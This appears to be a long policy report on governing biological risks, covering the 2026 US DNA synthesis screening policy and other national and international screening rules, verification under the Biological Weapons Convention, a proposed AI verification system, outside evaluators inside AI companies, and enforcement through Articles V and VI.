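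Lists of dangerous organisms also become outdated for more ordinary reasons. Under the 2024 framework, the definition of a sequence of concern was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an unlisted organism. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. Without it, each supplier would have had to decide how much evidence was enough to treat a gene as dangerous, and the strictest would have turned away customers whom others accepted.

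Screening costs money and delays some orders. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British-focused analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The cost estimate should be fairly reliable, but the benefits depend on how likely a rare attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and nobody can measure either with any confidence.

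### The international standard and IBBIS

ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in March 2024, is the closest thing to a worldwide rule. It covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes and gene fragments, and includes requirements for biosecurity screening. Companies in any country can adopt it without waiting for a treaty, but adoption is voluntary and ISO does not inspect the companies that do. Governments and large customers could give the standard more force by buying only from suppliers that an independent body has certified.

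The value of a certificate depends on the supplier's screening software, and small suppliers may struggle to afford good software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers an open-source screening tool that any supplier can use, so the price of software is less of a reason not to screen. Suppliers still need trained staff to investigate matches, and such staff can be harder to find in countries with few virologists.

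Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, has proposed that by 2030 more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. These targets make progress measurable, but they would leave up to a fifth of companies outside the system. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), whose programme depends on screening, make the welcome admission that technical change could one day make it less dependable than they had hoped. They say Sentinel Bio would then give screening a lower priority.

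### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined scientists, former officials and DNA suppliers in a letter asking American legislators to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised the letter. Its text in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) would apply the requirement to DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines. Both groups would have to check sequences and customers, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening.

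The letter's signatories hold an unusually broad range of views. They include Drew Endy, who thinks current chatbots add little risk, and Andy Weber, who is much more worried. The letter accommodates both views by calling the evidence on present risks "genuinely mixed" and stating that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Governments could take the same approach internationally and agree to screen DNA orders without first settling the argument over uplift.

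The letter's proposal is much narrower than the one Semafor attributed to the three chief executives, which was for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. The letter contains no duties for AI developers, so Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were recommending rules for another industry. That does not make the recommendation wrong, and the chief executives of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa, also signed it. Their companies already screen and would gain if competitors had to bear the same cost.

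### The American rules of November 2026

The White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, and replaces the 2024 framework, which President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, presents it as the first policy to make federally funded researchers buy from approved suppliers. The 2024 framework had already made screening by the supplier a condition of federal funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The larger change in 2026 is that the government will test suppliers' screening, which suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework.

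The new policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from what the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how federal agencies divide the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and verifies the organisations that screen orders. The health department publishes the list of suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

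To get on the list, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attempts at misuse. A benchtop machine will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

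The penalties fall mainly on the researchers and institutions that receive the funding. They can lose it immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, even if most of their scientists never order anything dangerous.

Experts quoted by 王 welcomed the policy but saw weaknesses in it. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of the wording vague and criticised the minimum sequence length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does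 not require it. She also noted that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Another concern is that NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and run tests within months, and its duties depend on the availability of funds. If it falls behind, the government will have to choose between delaying the rules and approving suppliers it has not properly tested. Esvelt also expects much more work for university biosafety officers, who are already setting up the committees that the July policy on high-risk research requires.

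The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to, and a supplier with only private customers can ignore the policy. This is a serious weakness because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding.

Only legislation could cover the whole American market, and it would be harder to reverse than an executive policy, which the next president could withdraw. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result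 early in 2027. California has considered its own bill, AB 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules.

### British and European approaches

On 8 October 2024, Britain issued guidance on screening synthetic DNA, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The guidance is for both suppliers and users, but it is not law. A British supplier that ignores it may lose customers who care about security but gain others who want faster delivery.

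In December 2025 the European Commission proposed going further, with a Biotech Act that would create legal duties to screen sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. Unlike the American policy, these duties would apply regardless of how a customer's research was funded, so they would also cover private laboratories. The proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it, and they often change such texts considerably.

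American policy may influence European suppliers sooner than European law does. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules on access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to sell there. She also recommends aligning American requirements with ISO standards, so that suppliers would not have to meet several sets of rules. Market access is a strong incentive for a German company with American customers, but it does not affect companies that sell only in their own region, and an exporter could screen only its American orders.

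### Why one country without rules matters

If ten countries require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders and an eleventh does not, suppliers in the eleventh have lower costs and can deliver faster. They attract honest customers who are short of money as well as people who want to avoid scrutiny. Suppliers in the other ten lose business by following the rules, and may press their governments to relax them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that some American companies and many foreign ones did not screen, and that this gave them a market advantage.

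Border checks are a poor substitute because a tube of synthetic DNA is small and looks much like any other laboratory sample. American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. A government can forbid its laboratories to buy from unapproved foreign suppliers, as the United States now does for those with federal grants, but the laboratories that obey will mostly be ones that posed little danger.

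Benchtop machines could make location matter less. In a statement carried by *The Scientist*, the manufacturer DNA Script announced agreements to distribute its machines in Latin America, Japan and South Korea, where researchers often wait a long time for DNA from distant suppliers. The machines benefit those laboratories, but no supplier sees the order, so the check has to be in the machine or its software, and the rules of the buyer's country may be the only ones that apply.

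Gaps in international rules are a bigger problem for AI models than for synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders still has to make and ship each one, whereas a developer in a country without rules can publish a model once and make it available worldwide. An agreement on DNA could therefore do a lot of good if most of the large producers joined, while one on open-weight models could fail because of a single capable developer outside it.

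### What a mutual-recognition agreement would need

Under a mutual-recognition agreement, each country would accept suppliers that the others had approved. An American university could then buy from a supplier on a British list without an American inspection of that supplier. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They could do so because each had spent years examining how the other's inspectors worked.

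The parties would first need to agree on a common minimum standard for which sequences need attention, how thoroughly to check a customer, and how long to keep records. ISO 20688-2 could provide the basis, but governments would need to add a way to revise the technical details every year or so.

The agencies would also need to trust one another's tests. If NIST had tested a screener with simulated orders, a European agency would want to know how difficult the test was before accepting the result. The agencies could share their methods confidentially and occasionally test one another's suppliers. A public list should show only whether a supplier has passed, because detailed results would help customers choose a good supplier but would also show attackers which suppliers were weak.

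When a DNA supplier turns away a suspicious customer, suppliers in other countries should hear about it quickly, but the order may contain a company's unpublished invention and the customer may be innocent. Each country could name one office to receive reports of refused orders and pass on the customer's identity and the reason for the refusal, while reserving the sequence for investigators. Customers would need a way to correct these reports, because a single error could cut a laboratory off from suppliers in many countries.

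Members could suspend recognition of a country that stopped enforcing its rules. New members would need help to join, including free software, training and perhaps a shared regional testing office. Without that help, many BWC parties would see the agreement as another export-control club, and suppliers outside it would have little reason to change. China would be especially important because it has a large DNA synthesis industry, but American officials might hesitate to rely on Chinese inspections even if they were technically sound.

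Governments could not yet do the same for AI models, because they have not agreed on a test whose results they could all recognise. They could start by recognising each other's vetting of users. A scientist whom a Brazilian agency had approved to use sensitive tools would not have to apply again to each developer in Britain or Japan. Each government would then rely on the others to judge their own scientists, including those in military laboratories.

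## Checking whether states and laboratories comply

A government that relies on another country's vetting of its scientists, or on its promise not to make weapons with AI, will want evidence that the other country is keeping its word. Gathering and judging that evidence is called verification. International inspectors do this for nuclear and chemical weapons. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent years negotiating a similar system but failed to agree on one. In 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to check compliance with the convention.

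### Why biology is hard to check

A vaccine institute has most of what a biological weapons programme needs. James Lewis recalls in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that early efforts at control considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can grow germs. An inspector who finds a large fermenter, a freezer of anthrax bacteria and staff trained to handle them still knows very little about what the site is for.

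Some BWC specialists have concluded that true verification may be impossible because an observer cannot immediately distinguish legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). An inspector with more time might do better. A real vaccine project should have plans for clinical trials, correspondence with a drug regulator and, eventually, a vaccine. Inspectors would have good reason to question a project that had run for ten years without any of these.

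Small quantities also make compliance hard to check. A state does not need to keep a stockpile of a pathogen if it can grow one from a vial, and it can destroy the evidence before inspectors visit.

Compliance is even harder to check for software, because an inspector can watch a laboratory delete a design tool but cannot know whether someone has a copy at home. The tools are also spread across 76 countries, according to a count that Chan and colleagues cite.

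### What nuclear inspectors count

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each plant keeps accounts of its material. The amount it held at the start of the year, plus what arrived and minus what left, should equal the amount there at the end. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. If the accounts and the measurements differ by more than measurement error can explain, the state must explain the difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so inspectors can judge how serious a discrepancy is.

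Inspectors can account for plutonium because it does not multiply, takes a large plant to produce and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Bacteria can multiply overnight, so a laboratory could grow a second supply from a drop of one declared vial and still show an inspector every vial it had declared.

Even nuclear accounting can miss work that a state does not declare, a weakness that would matter in biology. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, while IAEA inspectors were checking its declared material. The agency later gained wider rights to obtain information and environmental samples, which it uses to look for undeclared work.

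Some of the hardware behind AI is easier to account for than germs are. Developers train the most capable general-purpose models on many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in data centres that use very large amounts of electricity. Governments could count the chips and ask their owners what they had trained on them. They would learn much less this way about biological design tools, many of which can run on equipment a university already owns, and they would not learn what people did with copies of a finished model.

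### What chemical inspectors visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because it also covers an industry with peaceful uses. Its parties declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of these plants to check the declarations. A party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The host may cover equipment and withhold files unrelated to the suspicion, but must then try to address the inspectors' concern another way.

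Inspectors have had the most success with chemical weapons that states declared. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. They have had less success with undeclared weapons. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, but a few months later someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. No party is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a mistaken accusation would harm the accuser diplomatically.

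| Method | In biology | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for quantities | A poor fit, because organisms multiply | A poor fit for models, which people can copy, but possible for large numbers of chips |
| Declarations and routine visits | Possible for high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefence centres | Possible for large developers and data centres |
| Challenge inspections | Possible, though a laboratory may be able to clean up first | Possible, if the company has kept records that it cannot secretly change |
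| Taking samples | Can show which organism was present, but seldom why | Testers can question a model, but not a copy they don't know about |
| Protecting secrets | Essential for drug companies and biodefence | Essential for model weights and users' data |

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In the early 1990s, BWC parties asked a group of government experts which checks might work. The experts examined 21 measures and reported in 1993 that a combination could be useful, but that no single one would be enough. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a compromise text of about 200 pages.

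The protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and asked about anything unclear. It could also have investigated suspected violations, including outbreaks that looked deliberate.

The United States announced in July 2001 that it would not support the text. Nass's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* lists three reasons given by the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley: cheats could still hide their work, inspectors might learn American companies' trade secrets, and visits to biodefence laboratories might expose weaknesses or secret but legal research. Nass got the list from a chatbot, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Mahley's public statement at the time.

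At a review conference that December, the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Other governments refused, and the conference adjourned for a year without a final agreement.

The first American objection is the strongest, because a random visit to a declared vaccine plant would be very unlikely to uncover a secret laboratory elsewhere. Supporters of the protocol could reply that visits would still make cheating more expensive, because a government would need separate buildings and staff to keep its weapons programme away from declared sites.

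The trade-secrets objection is weaker, since chemical companies had been admitting inspectors since 1997. But a drug company may have more to lose than a chemical company, because a single bacterial strain can be worth more than the factory that grows it.

The objection about biodefence shows how hard it is to judge intent. American agencies were then running secret defensive projects. In one, they built a small germ-production plant from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Foreign inspectors might have taken this for a violation, but it was also the sort of project that other governments would have wanted to ask about.

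### What the annual declarations do

Without a protocol, BWC parties still have the confidence-building measures (CBMs), a set of forms they agreed in 1986 and later expanded. Parties use them to report each year on laboratories, biodefence and vaccine plants, and also to report unusual outbreaks, national laws and past weapons programmes.

The forms give other governments a baseline. If a state declares a new high-containment laboratory, a neighbour can ask what it is for. If satellite images show a laboratory that the state left out, the neighbour can ask why. But the duty to report is only politically binding, many parties fail to submit the forms, and no international body checks the answers. The Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme, and Russia chose to acknowledge the programme only in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

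Delegates provisionally agreed new wording on confidence-building measures in August 2026, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. Russia had wanted the text to take account of existing proposals, such as its own proposal for declaring military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events.

Governments may also reconsider inspections. Delegates to the BWC Working Group agree that the 2027 Review Conference should create a new group on compliance and verification, open to all parties, but they have argued about what it should cover. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February the United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require the destruction of existing ones. Many delegations resisted. Some also wanted checks on Article X's promise of peaceful exchange, and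 others pointed out that further articles contain prohibitions too.

Delegates were also divided over whether every verification measure should be legally binding. Voluntary measures could add useful information, but a state with something to hide would not volunteer. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". By the end of that session, negotiators had provisionally agreed on almost all the points the new group might discuss.

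### Trump's proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to risky research abroad, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had mostly avoided the subject of verification since 2001. But it took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), and neither the White House nor the State Department published an accompanying plan. The United States did not submit a working paper to the BWC meetings that December, but it briefed several governments and held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December.

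The flyer for the event, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions, including "What exactly is AI?", and advertised a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement" of the treaty.

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. According to The Trench, he said AI could improve the CBMs and help states fill in the forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, help trace its source, and strengthen DNA synthesis screening. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures". At the end of the speech he returned to verification and called for new thinking, but did not mention AI.

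| Question | What US officials have specified |
|---|---|
| Who would run the system? | No operator. Trump hoped for a constructive UN role. |
| What data would it use? | DiNanno named areas such as supply chains and DNA orders, but no datasets or rules for access to them. |
| How accurate must it be? | No standard. |
| What happens after a warning? | No procedure. |
| Must states take part? | No legal form. |

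These uses could be worthwhile even if they never become a verification system. For example, software that helps a small health ministry complete its CBM forms would give other governments more information at little cost, though it would not show whether the information was true.

Russia gave the warmest public response. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea brilliant and suggested negotiating it and writing it into international agreements, according to a Responsible Statecraft article that the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reprinted. There was no text to accept, so this support did not commit Russia to anything. In December, its procedural objections cut the annual meeting of BWC parties to one day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The American event took place the same day and left many aspects of the proposal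 unresolved.

Most other governments said little in public. Outside government, NTI called Trump's attention to biological weapons "welcome and timely". In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Lentzos (2025) saw an opportunity to modernise the treaty and a responsibility to do so in a way that builds confidence and cooperation.

Fluegel thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical merits. He suggests that the United States could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for their CBMs, which would also serve Article X. This is a sensible way to keep the United States interested. But he warned in December 2025 that the interest might fade without further action, and at the 2026 talks the United States mostly sought to limit what the negotiators would promise. Iran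 was the only government that had submitted a working paper for the August session when it opened.

### What the data could show

Advocates of AI monitoring want to combine many sources of information. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in a partisan American newsletter, gives one of the longer lists of sources and claims that AI can turn them into a continuous early-warning system. The essay is more useful as a list of ideas than as evidence that they work, and it wrongly places the next BWC Review Conference in 2026.

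**Publications** show who has which skills, who works with whom, and what they are studying. AI can read far more papers, patents and grant records than analysts can. If scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, that may also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. But biologists also stop publishing when they join a company or run out of money.

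Sequences in genomic databases can show signs of engineering. These signs reveal little about purpose, because laboratories routinely engineer organisms to make insulin and test vaccines. A weapons laboratory would be unlikely to deposit its work in a public database. The same analysis is more useful when investigators have a sample from a suspicious outbreak. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in AI for tracing the source of an attack and for disease surveillance.

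**Procurement records** helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not account for much of it, and in 1995 it admitted to having made biological weapons. The inspectors had unusually strong powers because Iraq had just lost a war. A smaller programme could buy less, spread its orders among several companies or use domestic supplies.

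Records of **DNA synthesis orders** link a DNA sequence to a customer and an address, so an order for part of a dangerous virus is more specific evidence than the purchase of a fermenter. But the records belong to private companies and do not cover states that make their own DNA.

**Environmental samples** can show that an organism was present at a site, but usually not why it was there. Some dangerous germs occur naturally. Anthrax, for example, persists in soil where infected cattle have died. Since 2003, BioWatch, an American network of air samplers, has detected listed germs well over a hundred times, but nobody has linked any of these detections to an attack.

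Evidence from samples can also contribute to a serious mistake. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly on the evidence of soil collected nearby. American officials said the soil contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, although CEPA presents the case as one of suspected biological weapons. Outside experts disputed the soil finding, and the United States never produced convincing proof that the factory had made weapons.

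### A worked example of false alarms

Even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, because illicit work is so rare. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

Suppose an AI system examines 1,000,000 research activities around the world, of which 10 are illicit. With a sensitivity of 95%, it flags 95% of the illicit activities, or 9.5 of the 10 on average. With a specificity of 99%, it clears 99% of the 999,990 innocent activities and wrongly flags the other 1%, or about 10,000.

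Of about 10,010 flags, 9.5 are correct, or roughly 0.1%. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would reduce false alarms to about 100.

| | 99% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit activities flagged | 9.5 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Innocent activities flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.1% | About 9% |

If each flag took an expert a working week to investigate, the less accurate system would keep more than 200 people busy for a year, and they would clear about a thousand laboratories for each one they caught. They might well start to treat every flag as a false alarm. With the more accurate system, two or three people could do the work, but about ten in eleven of the laboratories they investigated would still be innocent, so a flag would justify no more than questioning the laboratory.

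Narrowing the search first would make the system's flags more reliable. If investigators had used intelligence to narrow the search to 1,000 activities that included all 10 illicit ones, the system with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 and correctly flag 9.5, so about half its flags would be right. AI may therefore be more useful for examining a short list of suspicious activities than for monitoring all life-science research.

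Combining data sources should also help, but the gain would be limited because their false alarms would often be related. A coronavirus vaccine laboratory, for example, may publish on immune escape, order viral genes and buy protective equipment, all for the same innocent reason. If inspectors acted only when two systems both raised a flag, and each system had 99% specificity, the combined specificity would be 99.99% if their errors were unrelated, but often lower in practice. Requiring two flags would also miss more of the illicit work.

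Nobody could measure the system's sensitivity with much confidence either. Developers would have only a handful of known weapons programmes to test it on, most of them from before modern biotechnology, and a state that knew what the system looked for could change its behaviour. Keeping the criteria secret would make evasion harder, but other governments would then have to trust whoever ran the system. At the Geneva event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to ensure that AI-assisted verification works and keeps people's confidence. The Trench reports that the American speakers sidestepped the questions.

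The more basic problem is that the BWC has no inspectors to investigate when an AI system flags a laboratory. An inspector could visit the laboratory, read its notebooks and talk to junior staff separately from their director. A government that has only the AI system's warning can ask the suspected state for an explanation, but the state can give a false one. AI could make inspectors much more efficient, but the parties would first have to agree to inspections.

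### Outside evaluators in AI companies

The companies that build AI models hold the best evidence about them, and outsiders mostly see what those companies choose to publish. Customs records and satellite images reveal little about the models.

Amodei wants every leading AI developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this voluntarily, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other developers.

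For biological risks, an evaluator could repeat the company's virology tests, compare the model that passed them with the one on sale, and check whether staff had switched off a filter to please a large customer. The comparison is technically easy because the company can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, and any later change to the weights will produce a different fingerprint. Even a harmless update would change the fingerprint, so evaluators would need to know which changes call for a new test.

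Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas evaluators invited by a company may depend on its goodwill. Even with legal powers, supervisors at the US Federal Reserve who had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank did not make the bank fix them quickly enough before it failed in 2023. An evaluator who finds a problem needs to be able to report it to someone outside the company, and the company needs a deadline to respond.

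Few AI evaluators are virologists, so a team might confirm that a company had followed its written procedure for biological tests without noticing that the tests were too easy. Governments could add biologists to the team for those parts of the work.

### Usage logs and incident reports

Logs of users' conversations could provide the most direct evidence of misuse, as in Anthropic's five cases. They can show what someone asked over several weeks, which requests the model refused, and whether the person came back under another name. But companies delete many logs after a set time, and some business customers pay for services that keep none. When a state laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no logs.

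False alarms are a problem here too. If a company screened a million biology conversations with 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Staff would then read the unpublished ideas of thousands of honest scientists, some of whom work for the company's customers or competitors. Conversations may also contain patients' medical details, which privacy laws protect.

A company can limit the intrusion by having software search first and letting people read only the conversations it flags, with names removed until there is a good reason to restore them. Outside evaluators could read a sample of the flagged conversations at the company's offices, without taking copies, to judge whether staff had dismissed real warnings. They should also sample unflagged conversations to learn what the software misses. It would be better for a foreign government to seek a named user's records through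 a court in the company's country than to ask the company directly.

Incident reports require less access. Governments could require companies to tell a government office within a fixed time when someone steals a model's weights, when a safeguard against biological misuse fails, or when a user appears to be planning an attack. California's law on leading AI developers, signed in September 2025, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports depend on the company noticing the problem and recognising how serious it is. A company that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that never looks, so regulators should not treat a low number as proof of safety.

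Companies can protect their trade secrets without keeping evaluators out, because an evaluator can test a model on the company's servers and leave with only the results. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have worked under similar limits for decades. Companies are harder to reassure when the evaluators come from another country, because model weights fit on portable drives and are worth far more than a sample from a chemical plant. An American company would probably refuse to admit Chinese government experts, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about Americans. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and show the other side how they test, but each government would then have to trust the other to report the results honestly.

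## What happens to those who break the rules

If an inspector, an outside evaluator or an intelligence service found evidence of a violation, somebody would still have to act on it. Police can arrest a student and a regulator can fine a company. Punishing a state is much harder, because only the UN Security Council can impose penalties that every country must enforce, and each of its five permanent members can veto them.

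### Consultation under Article V

UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) points out that the words "verification" and "enforcement" do not appear in the BWC. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have sent complaints about the use of biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General for investigation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a weaker text, which sends complaints to the Security Council, where both had a veto.

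A government that suspects another party would normally start with Article V, under which parties promise to consult and cooperate to solve problems. It can ask the other government privately for an explanation. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can ask for a meeting of all the parties, which should take place within 60 days under a procedure agreed in 1991. The parties that attend share the cost.

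Cuba was the first to ask for such a meeting, after it accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect. In August 1997, each government had 30 minutes to present its case, according to UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022). Thirteen parties then sent written observations. The final report, about six months after the process began, stated that the parties could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

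Many delegations were satisfied with how the meeting went, and Cuba did not take the matter further. But Article V is better suited to clearing up a misunderstanding than to establishing guilt, because everyone present, including the accuser and the accused, must agree on the conclusions.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and should submit "all possible evidence" with the complaint. The Council can choose whether to investigate, and every party has promised to cooperate if it does. No government used this procedure until 2022.

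Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and soon claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. In June it sent written questions to the US and Ukrainian governments and asked for an Article V meeting, which took place in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. The 89 parties that attended reached no consensus. According to The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, a large majority rejected the accusations in their national statements, although many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America were more cautious.

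On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council that the United States and Ukraine had not provided the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Russia attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only when a draft would otherwise have passed.

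The members that abstained gave reasons, which the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) summarises. Mexico, Ireland and Albania said Russia had not provided the evidence needed for an investigation. Mexico also thought it unrealistic for a commission to form, investigate and report within 28 days. Norway objected that the government making the complaint had also written the resolution. India and Brazil called for a binding verification system. China supported an investigation because, in its view, Russia's questions in Geneva had gone unanswered.

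The procedure worked well in one respect, because a permanent member with a weak case could not get the Council to endorse it. But the Council had no neutral experts of its own to examine the evidence, so members relied on their national assessments. Russia continued to make the allegations in every forum on biological weapons in 2023, according to SIPRI.

A well-supported complaint against a permanent member would be a harder test. Under the UN Charter, a Security Council member that is a party to a dispute should abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement, arguably including a decision to investigate. The Council has mostly ignored this rule for decades. If Russia and the United States had followed it in 2022, the draft would still have failed, with one vote in favour, two against and twelve abstentions. In a stronger case, the rule could stop the accused member from blocking an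 investigation, but its allies could still block it.

### Investigating an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly established this mechanism in 1987. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, including one on another country's territory. If the evidence is convincing enough, the Secretary-General sends a team to collect samples and interview witnesses, has laboratories analyse the samples, and reports the results to all UN members.

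*Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) describes the earlier investigations, some of which took place before the mechanism formally existed.

| Years | Place | Accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Chemical and toxin weapons used by the Soviet Union and its allies | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran and Iraq | Chemical weapons used by Iraq | Confirmed |
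| 1992 | Mozambique | A chemical attack by rebels | Inconclusive |
| 1992 | Azerbaijan | Chemical weapons used by Armenia, which asked for the investigation to clear itself | No evidence found |
| 2013 | Syria | Chemical weapons used in the civil war | Confirmed in four of seven cases |

Nobody has yet used the mechanism to investigate an attack with germs. It also needs the cooperation of the country where the alleged attack happened. In the early 1980s, the United States attributed "yellow rain" to toxin weapons, but the accused governments in Asia refused to cooperate, so investigators could not examine the sites. Independent scientists later concluded that the yellow rain probably had a natural cause.

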